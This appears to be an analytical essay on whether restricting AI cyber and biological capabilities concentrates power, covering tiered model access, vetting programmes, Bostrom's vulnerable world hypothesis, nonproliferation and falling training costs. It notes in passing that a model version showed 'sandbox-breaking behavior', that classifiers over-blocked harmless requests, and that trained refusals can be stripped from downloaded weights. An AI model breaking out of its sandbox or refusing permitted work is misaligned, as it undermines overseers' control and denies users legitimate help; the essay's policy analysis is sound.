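# Whether restricting AI capabilities to prevent cyber and biological misuse centralises power

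## What is being restricted, and what centralisation means

AI systems can now find security flaws in widely used software and give detailed advice on laboratory work with pathogens. People who defend computer networks or develop medicines want these abilities, but so do some people who intend misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. Developers and governments have responded with capability restrictions, which either limit who can build, obtain or use a system able to do a dangerous task, or stop the system from doing it. Supporters think these restrictions prevent attacks, while critics think they work only by giving a few companies or governments control of the technology, and that this control is itself dangerous.

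Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it announced in April 2026, shows what the parties are arguing about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page that presents the scheme for sharing the model, attributes its strength in security work to its general skill with code, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the holes in it. According to Anthropic, the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and was better than earlier models at working out how to exploit them. The company gave access to around 50 selected organisations and said it had no plans to release that model to the public, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026). Less than three months later, it released a public model of the same class with protections added. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level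 model for general use* (2026) contrasted this release with the company's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Since then Anthropic has sold the same model under two names: Fable, which is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations and individuals the company has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes them as having identical weights and differing only in their safeguards. Anthropic also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not think it can replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The company kept the two-version arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If a member of the public asks Fable to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage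 of a flaw, an older, weaker model answers, whereas a penetration-testing firm with the right approval can have Mythos write it. Anthropic decides who gets this access, and the dispute is over whether anyone should make that decision and, if so, who.

### The technical terms

A model of this kind consists of a very large array of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs it. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Using the finished model is called inference, and a single use costs very little by comparison.

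Whoever controls a model's weights therefore controls the model. If the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, the model is closed. Users send requests to a service, and the developer can monitor, limit or withdraw their use. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases described as "open" leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can change the model but not reproduce it.

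Developers use several kinds of safeguards. They train a model to refuse certain requests, which changes the model's weights. They run filters, often separate AI models called classifiers, that block inputs and outputs that look dangerous. They also monitor use over time to spot customers whose individually harmless questions add up to something harmful. Filters and monitoring work only where the developer runs the service. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can often undo the trained refusals with a little further training.

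### Four places to limit a capability

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) made an early general case for capability restrictions. The restrictions it lists include controls on the resources needed to develop a model, on who can access it, on what people may use it for, and on its outputs. Treating the release of weights separately gives four points at which someone can intervene: building the model, releasing its weights, granting access to a service, and answering a given request.

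A limit on building is the most drastic, since it keeps the capability from existing outside an approved group. A government might license large training runs or ration the chips they need. Such limits are hard to target precisely. If skill at breaking software comes from skill at writing it, nobody can forbid building models that find flaws without also forbidding the best programming tools. Limits may be more precise in biology, because developers can remove some dangerous material from the training data. Builders can also now use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another and passes on part of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. Bengio and colleagues note that this can work even when the stronger model is closed.

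A developer can release a model only once. Until then it can use any other control, but afterwards it has little left except the licence, a legal document that sets out how people may use the model. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence forbade military use but whose models were allegedly used by Chinese military researchers anyway.

A provider grants access to a service based on who the customer is and what work they do, and it can change that decision later. OpenAI moved toward this approach in April 2026, when it offered a more permissive security model to vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as less emphasis on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them.

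A limit on answering applies to the request instead. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the customer receives a reply from an older model. This is the narrowest of the four controls, since the same customer can still use the model for everything else. Its errors are also the most visible. A classifier cannot detect intentions, and a hospital's security team may type the same sentence as a criminal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company tuned the first version to catch some harmless requests, and reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. By November, the company said in Help Net Security, the newest version produced about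 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor in early testing, with safeguards that were, by the company's own assessment, just as robust. Anderljung and Hazell call the general problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse.

In practice, companies combine the controls on access and on answering, so what the system will do depends on who is asking. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* gives the results of Anthropic's tests of this using multi-stage attack exercises. For the general public, the safeguards stopped the exercise at the first prompt every time. For users with the basic level of approval, meant for defensive work, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. For approved red teams, who are professionals hired to attack systems, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the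 same success rate as without safeguards. The model therefore retains the full capability, and only a layer of software and a decision about each account keep the public from using it.

This also shows how the four controls depend on each other. Rules about access and answers work only while the weights stay private. They also bind only one company's customers, so they don't restrict the use of other providers' models. When OpenAI began its own vetting programme, it wrote in *trusted access for cyber* that many cyber-capable models would soon be broadly available from different providers, including open-weight ones.

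### Three kinds of centralisation

In this dispute, centralisation means a fall in the number of independent actors who build powerful AI, decide who may use it, or enforce the rules on it. Participants often fail to distinguish between these three roles, and this causes much of the disagreement.

Development becomes more centralised when fewer organisations can build frontier AI, for example because a licensing law, a chip shortage or high costs reduce the number of developers from ten to three. Access becomes more centralised when fewer people or organisations decide how AI may be used. Enforcement becomes more centralised when fewer of them watch for violations and punish them.

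Suppose fifty AI developers must all obey one safety rule, such as a ban on models helping to synthesise a listed pathogen, and a single inspectorate checks them and fines those who break it. This centralises enforcement but not development, because the fifty developers still compete and a customer whom one of them treats badly can go to another. Aircraft makers and food producers are regulated in a similar way. An AI rule could still drive some developers out of business if compliance costs too much, which has to be checked for each rule, but the existence of a single inspectorate does not imply that it would.

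Other combinations are just as possible.

| Arrangement | Who can build | Who decides on use | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty developers, one safety rule, one inspectorate | Fifty developers | Each developer, within the rule | The inspectorate |
| One dominant developer that publishes its weights | One developer | Every user | Almost nobody |
| Several developers, each vetting users of its own best model | Several developers | Each developer, for its own model | Each developer |
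| One state that licenses training and approves users | Licence holders | The state | The state |

The vetting programmes of 2026 belong in the third row. They took no competitor out of the market, so they did not directly centralise development, but their effect on access is clearer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a "new power center" in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for admission. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company sets the criteria, checks identity documents, requires most participants to let it retain their data, and may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. For the tier with the fewest blocks, it reviews each applicant together with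 the US government. This joint review is hard to classify, because the government might check the company's judgement or the two might come to act as a single decision-maker.

OpenAI tried to answer the charge in advance in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It denied that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria, identity checks and more automation in place of case-by-case choices. The Standard's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model* contrasted OpenAI's programme, for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with Anthropic's offer at that time to about 40 large technology organisations. But however many defenders a company admits, it still decides the rule for admission, even if publishing that rule makes its power more predictable and less arbitrary.

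Frontier AI was already concentrated before anyone restricted it, because few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Centralisation is a change from that starting point, so critics can fairly blame a restriction only for the concentration it adds.

### The two positions

The case for restriction starts with how much harm misuse could do. Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits on capabilities are warranted when the potential harm is high, other interventions are insufficient, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Supporters add that a developer that has been too cautious can widen access later, as Anthropic did within months, but one that has published dangerous weights cannot take them back. Even a temporary restriction helps if defenders get the capability first and use the time to repair what they protect. These arguments do not require a monopoly, and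 many supporters do not want one. Özcan and colleagues, for example, propose tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed, with developers sharing more as the evidence of safety improves.

Critics reply that restrictions protect nobody for long if they can be bypassed, so anyone serious about restriction will have to bring every capable developer under control. They fear that outcome more than misuse, because whoever holds the only powerful systems can abuse them and nobody else will have the means to resist. They would distribute AI widely, regulate the physical production of harmful materials, and invest in resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks even when attackers have the capability. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026), a short post by a software developer, makes a milder criticism. O’Shei accepts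 restricted access as a practical response, but he worries about the volunteers who maintain open-source software, who have no corporate security budget although the large vetted companies depend on their work. Anthropic's programme now takes applications from individual maintainers and aims to decide within two days, which partly addresses this concern. It does not address his other point, that all of this software will have to withstand attacks once equivalent models are available to everyone.

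### Why biology and cyber need separate answers

The critics' alternative has two halves, control of physical production and stronger defences, and they do not apply equally to the two dangers.

Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and skilled work, however good the advice someone has. A government can regulate suppliers and laboratories without restricting AI models. Anderljung and Hazell, who favour restrictions on AI, also think that some restrictions on these non-AI capabilities will be necessary. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who seek such weapons. They report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

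A cyberattack needs no such production, because the attacker's product is code, which the model itself can write. There is no supplier to license or shipment to inspect, so the half of the critics' proposal that concerns physical materials doesn't apply, and their case in cyber rests entirely on defence. Cyber defence has an advantage that biological defence lacks, because the skill that finds a flaw also helps to fix it, and one repair can protect every computer that installs it. KIOS reported that maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on phones and supercomputers, were already experimenting with Mythos Preview in April. The Linux Foundation's chief executive said these maintainers were overworked before AI arrived. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they leave open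 whether attackers or defenders will gain more from that.

Anthropic's restrictions treat cybersecurity and biology differently. The September version of Fable lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities but not exploit them, whereas in biology the company blocks most research tasks. Members of the public who can search for flaws can at least report and repair some of them. Few could do anything comparable with advice about a pathogen, because laboratories and health authorities provide vaccines, treatments and outbreak surveillance.

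## The argument that preventing misuse requires central control

Supporters and critics of capability restrictions often accept the same chain of reasoning and draw opposite lessons from it. Some supporters take it as a reason to put powerful AI under central control. Many critics take it as a reason to give up on restriction. The chain has five premises:

1. AI will let individuals or small groups cause a catastrophe.
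2. Some of them would do it.
3. One success is enough.
4. Someone must therefore control every source of the capability.
5. Only a central authority, or a few providers that it supervises, can do that.

The conclusion needs all five, and some of them hold up much better in biology than in cyber.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), predates today's AI systems and concerns technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

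Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the students it forced out would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the secret too. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after the loss of a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and enforced the ban with informants, raids and executions on the spot.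 In the pessimistic version, order collapses and the fighting stops only when nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilisation that has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

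- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly when states think their vital security is at stake.
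- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue ordinary self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers several ways to prevent disaster. Stopping all technological development would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and catastrophic in itself. Changing people's motives would hardly help if one person could cause the disaster, because the apocalyptic residual would have to shrink to zero. His two remaining general remedies are preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons not to.

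Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything that seems suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He argues that global governance is also needed because a national police force can act only within its own country. If one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, he writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" lacked the necessary controls, including states that refuse them because their constitutions protect privacy.

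Bostrom calls the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He gives no verdict on whether the remedies are worth their dangers, but he names some of those dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He also suggests narrower measures for particular technologies. For example, a state could leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine.

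The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he had not yet seen data showing this trend for bombs, poison, germs, computer hacking or any of the other usual examples. He added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". He argued that people can imagine extreme disasters from too much governance as easily as from too little, and he thought Bostrom had looked harder for overlooked benefits of governance than for overlooked costs.

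The missing trend is a good objection to the claim that the danger is already growing. It is less damaging to Bostrom's argument, because he thinks the danger could come from a single discovery, and the record before that discovery would look just as calm. But this also makes his hypothesis very hard to refute, and the lack of a refutation is not enough to justify a policy as drastic as universal surveillance.

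### Whether small groups could cause a catastrophe, and would

Bostrom judges this kind of vulnerability by how easy it is to cause harm and how much harm a single act does. The world is vulnerable if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause, or if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause. He imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year to produce a weapon. Most cities will probably survive if the weapon is one bulky nuclear device, but civilisation will probably fall within a few years if it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release.

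Biological weapons are the natural candidate for extreme harm that AI could make moderately easy, because a pathogen can keep spreading after an attacker releases it. Dan Hendrycks, who works on AI safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They recall that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and they argue that a similar group with AI guidance could do far worse. They also note that some AI systems without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. However, these benchmarks test knowledge, and they do not measure how much that knowledge would help an attacker who lacks laboratory skill.

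Cyberattacks fit the description of moderate harm that becomes extremely easy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how attackers who took over digital thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes until the power surges burned out transformers, which can take years to replace. That would be a disaster for a region, and the attackers would not need to buy any restricted material. To meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, though, they would have to do comparable damage to much of the world economy and prevent its repair for a decade. It is therefore more plausible that AI will let small groups do serious harm through cyberattacks than through biology, but less plausible that they could cause a civilisational catastrophe that way.

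Specialists in terrorism disagree about how much AI will change. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), AI developers and the risk-assessment teams at the British and American government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly expects AI-assisted planning to lower the barriers to catastrophic terrorism, though it says the effect could be smaller or much larger, especially in biology. It also reports no sign yet that AI lets groups cooperate in ways they couldn't before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, expects less change. It predicts that terrorists will adopt AI opportunistically as it spreads through ordinary software, with propaganda and recruitment among the most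 important uses, and that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These forecasts can all be right if AI helps most groups a little and one exceptional group a lot. The argument for central control requires only that one such group exists.

The evidence on motives also differs between the two fields. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them, so the number of groups that want mass death is small but not zero. Far more people have a motive for cyberattacks, because the attacks are profitable. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that North Korea has stolen billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. But thieves need banks to keep operating, and people who extort hospitals need them to be able to pay, so very few attackers who are after money want a catastrophe.

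The number of people with apocalyptic motives may also depend on how society tries to stop them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to the apocalyptic residual and why. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, surveillance on the scale of the High-tech Panopticon could create some of the people it is meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for a causal claim, and Ćirković is adding to Bostrom's framework more than refuting it. Still, anyone who defends central control has to consider how it affects people's motives for causing harm, as well as their opportunities to do so.

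### The arithmetic of many actors

Even if almost nobody wants to cause a catastrophe, a large enough group of people with the means will probably include someone who does. Let *p* be the chance that one person with access to a dangerous capability carries out a catastrophic attack in a given year, and let *N* be the number of people with access. The chance that this person does not attack is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the chance that nobody attacks is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance of at least one attack is

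1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the figure were exactly one in a million, a *p* of one in 10 million would mean that a tenth of those people succeeded each year.

| People with access | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance within ten years | Average wait for the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 years |
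| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 10 years |
| 100,000,000 | over 99.99% | practically 100% | about five weeks |

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a related model to explore why nobody has found alien civilisations. It has two parameters, one for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and one for its psychology and society. In the model, a civilisation's lifespan is less than 1 divided by the product of the two, much as the average wait in the table is 1 divided by *N* times *p*.

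The formula treats attackers' decisions as independent, but real attackers form teams and copy each other. If the million users belonged to fixed groups of ten that only attacked together, there would be 100,000 independent decisions and the yearly chance would drop to about 1%. Imitation has the opposite effect, because one attack may give other people the idea and raise *p* for everyone.

It also assigns everybody the same ability. A virologist with a laboratory is far more likely to succeed than a teenager with a laptop, and for most people *p* may be close to zero. The risk then comes mainly from the small number of people who have both the motive and the skill. AI could enlarge that group through uplift, which is how much more able a person is to do a harmful task with an AI system than with other available tools. This would raise the risk even if the number of users stayed the same.

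Finally, the comparison between ten thousand users and a million assumes that vetting is no better than choosing users at random. If checks on identity and employment made admitted users a tenth as likely to attack as randomly chosen ones, the yearly risk from ten thousand users would be 0.01%. Vetting could also do worse than random selection if would-be attackers try harder than other people to get in and can produce convincing credentials.

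A more basic objection is that nobody knows *p*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that such probabilities have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Differences that large matter because, with a million users, the yearly risk of an attack is 0.1% if *p* is one in a billion, but an attack within the year is practically certain if *p* is one in 100,000.

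The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting attacks. As long as the risk is small, cutting the number of people with access by 99% cuts the risk by about 99%, whatever *p* is. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk of devastation by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to cause devastation. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which would make a difference in 5% to 10% of cases if the uncertainty spans three to six orders. By the same reasoning, a hundredfold cut in access would make a difference in roughly a third to two-thirds of cases. Large restrictions on access look worthwhile on either calculation if the people who lose access cannot get the capability elsewhere.

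The arithmetic counts attacks, but a successful attack need not be a catastrophe. In October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died, and according to CTC Sentinel (2026) the attacks greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, which limited the harm. One successful attack is enough for a catastrophe if the attacker releases something that keeps spreading. The nearest equivalent in cyber is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, which were costly, but owners could wipe and repair their machines. In most of cyber, harm adds up attack by attack, so preventing half of the attacks prevents roughly half of the harm.

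### Whether someone must control every source

Even for a pandemic pathogen, where one successful attack is enough, controlling only some sources can greatly reduce the risk if serious attempts are rare. Suppose a restriction stops nine attackers out of ten. With a million users in the table above, the yearly risk falls from 9.5% to 1%. With 100 million users, attempts are more common and the risk falls only from near certainty to 63%, which still makes a successful attack very likely within a few years. The argument for total control therefore depends on serious attempts being common or on a long horizon, since even a yearly risk of 1% adds up to 63% over a century.

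A better point in the argument's favour is that attackers can choose where they get the capability. Suppose that only the ten thousand vetted users have access, but that each year there is a one in ten chance that somebody steals the weights and publishes them at the start of the year, giving a million people the model. The yearly risk is then about 1%, ten times the risk from the vetted users alone, and nearly all of it comes from the possible leak. If another developer releases an equivalent open-weight model, the risk is the same as if the weights had already leaked.

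*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond approved holders. It divides nonproliferation into compute security, information security and AI security.

Under the proposal for compute security, states would treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, owners would report every resale or relocation, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also detect their approximate location and shut down in an unauthorised country, or stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission.

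Information security protects the weights and the research ideas behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to guard against terrorists and against insiders who believe in publishing everything, but not against the most capable foreign intelligence services. Guarding against those services could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist.

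AI security applies to publicly available models, and the safeguards and vetting programmes of 2026 are close to what the paper proposes. The paper also proposes "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any one of these layers to be perfect, and they say that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution". They want it to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Their case depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability available to everyone helps attackers or defenders more. They think a technology that favours defenders should spread widely, and one that favours attackers and can cause a catastrophe should not. They put biology in the second group because a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. In cyber, they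 distinguish frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, from the systems that run power and water supplies, which may go unpatched for years or decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation for both cyber and biological misuse. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that criminals can ignore a licensing law. As training gets cheaper, a government must watch more people and use harsher methods to contain the same capability. Society also comes to depend on a barrier that fails all at once if somebody leaks the weights. Nonproliferation also leaves fewer models on the market, so many applications share the same weaknesses, as Windows computers did, and fewer researchers have the deep access that safety work requires.

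In any case, they doubt that the model is the right place for defences, because it cannot distinguish a marketer requesting a persuasive email from someone who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password. Email filters and browser protections can stop the trick whoever wrote the message. They would put defences against biological attacks where an attacker has to obtain materials, and they regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

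Hendrycks and colleagues could accept all of these defences and still ask why society should not also restrict access to models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly that a government that relies on keeping models scarce may neglect other defences. They also admit that open models and wide access would help if AI remains what they call a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend such measures "cautiously" and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

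They returned to the subject in 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan give three criteria for what makes an intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of anticipated harm and not harm that anyone has demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
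- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products somebody else might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger the justification it needs. They place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention, though one that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public. The international ban on publishing the weights of virology models would meet the first two criteria but not necessarily the third, since states could negotiate it as a treaty and ratify it in the ordinary way. The test does not cover Anthropic's vetting of its own customers, because that is not a government intervention, though the effect on a rejected applicant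 may be the same.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly fear that if a government tries to keep a capability scarce and it keeps spreading, each failure will become a reason for a stronger measure, from testing to licences to bans on open-weight models. They ask anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop. In one of their historical examples, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking. In another, the United States accepted a lasting expansion of federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

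The demand for demonstrated harm is hardest to defend in biology, where the first demonstration could be a pandemic and waiting for it would defeat the purpose. Bostrom warns that controls could be needed within hours or days of discovering a vulnerability. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for precaution when the justification is strong enough. Governments can meet their demand for such evidence in cyber, where smaller attacks usually provide it before larger ones occur.

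### Whether only a central authority can do it

The argument is weakest where it moves from controlling every source to central control. A rule can bind every developer without reducing their number, as with the fifty developers under one inspectorate. Making all of them test whether their models help users with pathogens requires a common standard and a penalty, but not a monopoly.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single government project with a monopoly on advanced AI, partly because satellites could easily spot it and rival states would have strong reason to sabotage it. They call their plan a "Multipolar Strategy". Within each country, they prefer mandatory testing and liability to licensing every developer, because good practice can change each year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Government testers would check the safeguards, because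 much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. If somebody used a model to cause significant harm, the law would presume that the developer was partly responsible, which would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards without waiting for an official to specify them.

Common testing has already begun in a mild form. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to adopt a voluntary review of models before release and to set up classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also has testing agreements with the major laboratories that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor favour "polycentricity", meaning oversight by several regulators rather than one, ideally in competition, so that a captured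 or incompetent agency does less damage.

Those who think central control is necessary reply that universal enforcement still needs an enforcer with power over everyone. A voluntary review does not bind a company that declines it. Mandatory testing binds only companies within the country's jurisdiction, and a developer abroad can publish weights that people everywhere can download. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that liability has limits too, since it is often uncertain what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work. A court also cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is a much weaker deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over. If the premises about catastrophe are true, attackers would use these gaps, and Bostrom's remark about even a single state applies.

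The reply is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original premise. A rule can cover everyone without one body enforcing it, because each state can enforce it on its own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states would do so out of self-preservation, as when the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms. If enough states do this, the world has many developers and many enforcers. But no state can be allowed to opt out, so some group of states must be able to put pressure on those that refuse. This centralises enforcement, sometimes considerably, even when development stays competitive. For instance, if every chip must renew its permission to operate, whoever issues that permission can switch off a political opponent's computers as well as a terrorist's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)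 describes a similar problem with better surveillance, which could expose bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but could also help an existing regime keep power.

The more damage a single gap in enforcement can do, the more widely the rules must be enforced. If a group of willing countries makes cyberattacks rarer and less severe, it benefits even if some attackers continue from elsewhere. But a contagious pathogen could still reach those countries from the least careful state, so the pressure for worldwide enforcement is much stronger in biology. The critics face this pressure too. If a single attack could be catastrophic, a DNA supplier that skips its checks is as much of a gap as an AI developer that skips its tests, and somebody must have the authority to make either comply.

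## How quickly restricted capabilities spread

Attackers who are refused a restricted capability can get it elsewhere once someone trains an equally capable model, copies an existing one or publishes a model's weights. How long that takes determines whether the restriction can stay light and temporary or has to become a permanent system of control.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training the best AI model costs more each year, but matching any given older model costs less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this fall to better hardware and algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years, growing by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. Better algorithms also reduced the computation needed for the same result. In image recognition, it halved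 every nine months between 2012 and 2022, falling by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

A developer needs fewer operations and pays less for each one, so the two factors multiply, cutting the cost about 3.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues give examples of similar declines. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year.

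Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years it is $100 million divided by *r*^*t*.

| Years since the capability appeared | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
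| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |
| 6 | $137,000 | $2,100 |

After four years, a small company could pay for the training at the slower rate, and many individuals could at the faster rate. These sums cover only the computation. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs also require talented engineers, so money alone doesn't guarantee a capable model. Distillation makes catching up easier, because a follower doesn't have to discover everything independently.

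### Who gets a capability first

Falling costs help the leading developers as well as those behind them. Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money invested in training, and this function improves over time. As it improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given sum buys higher performance (the performance effect). Both terms come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

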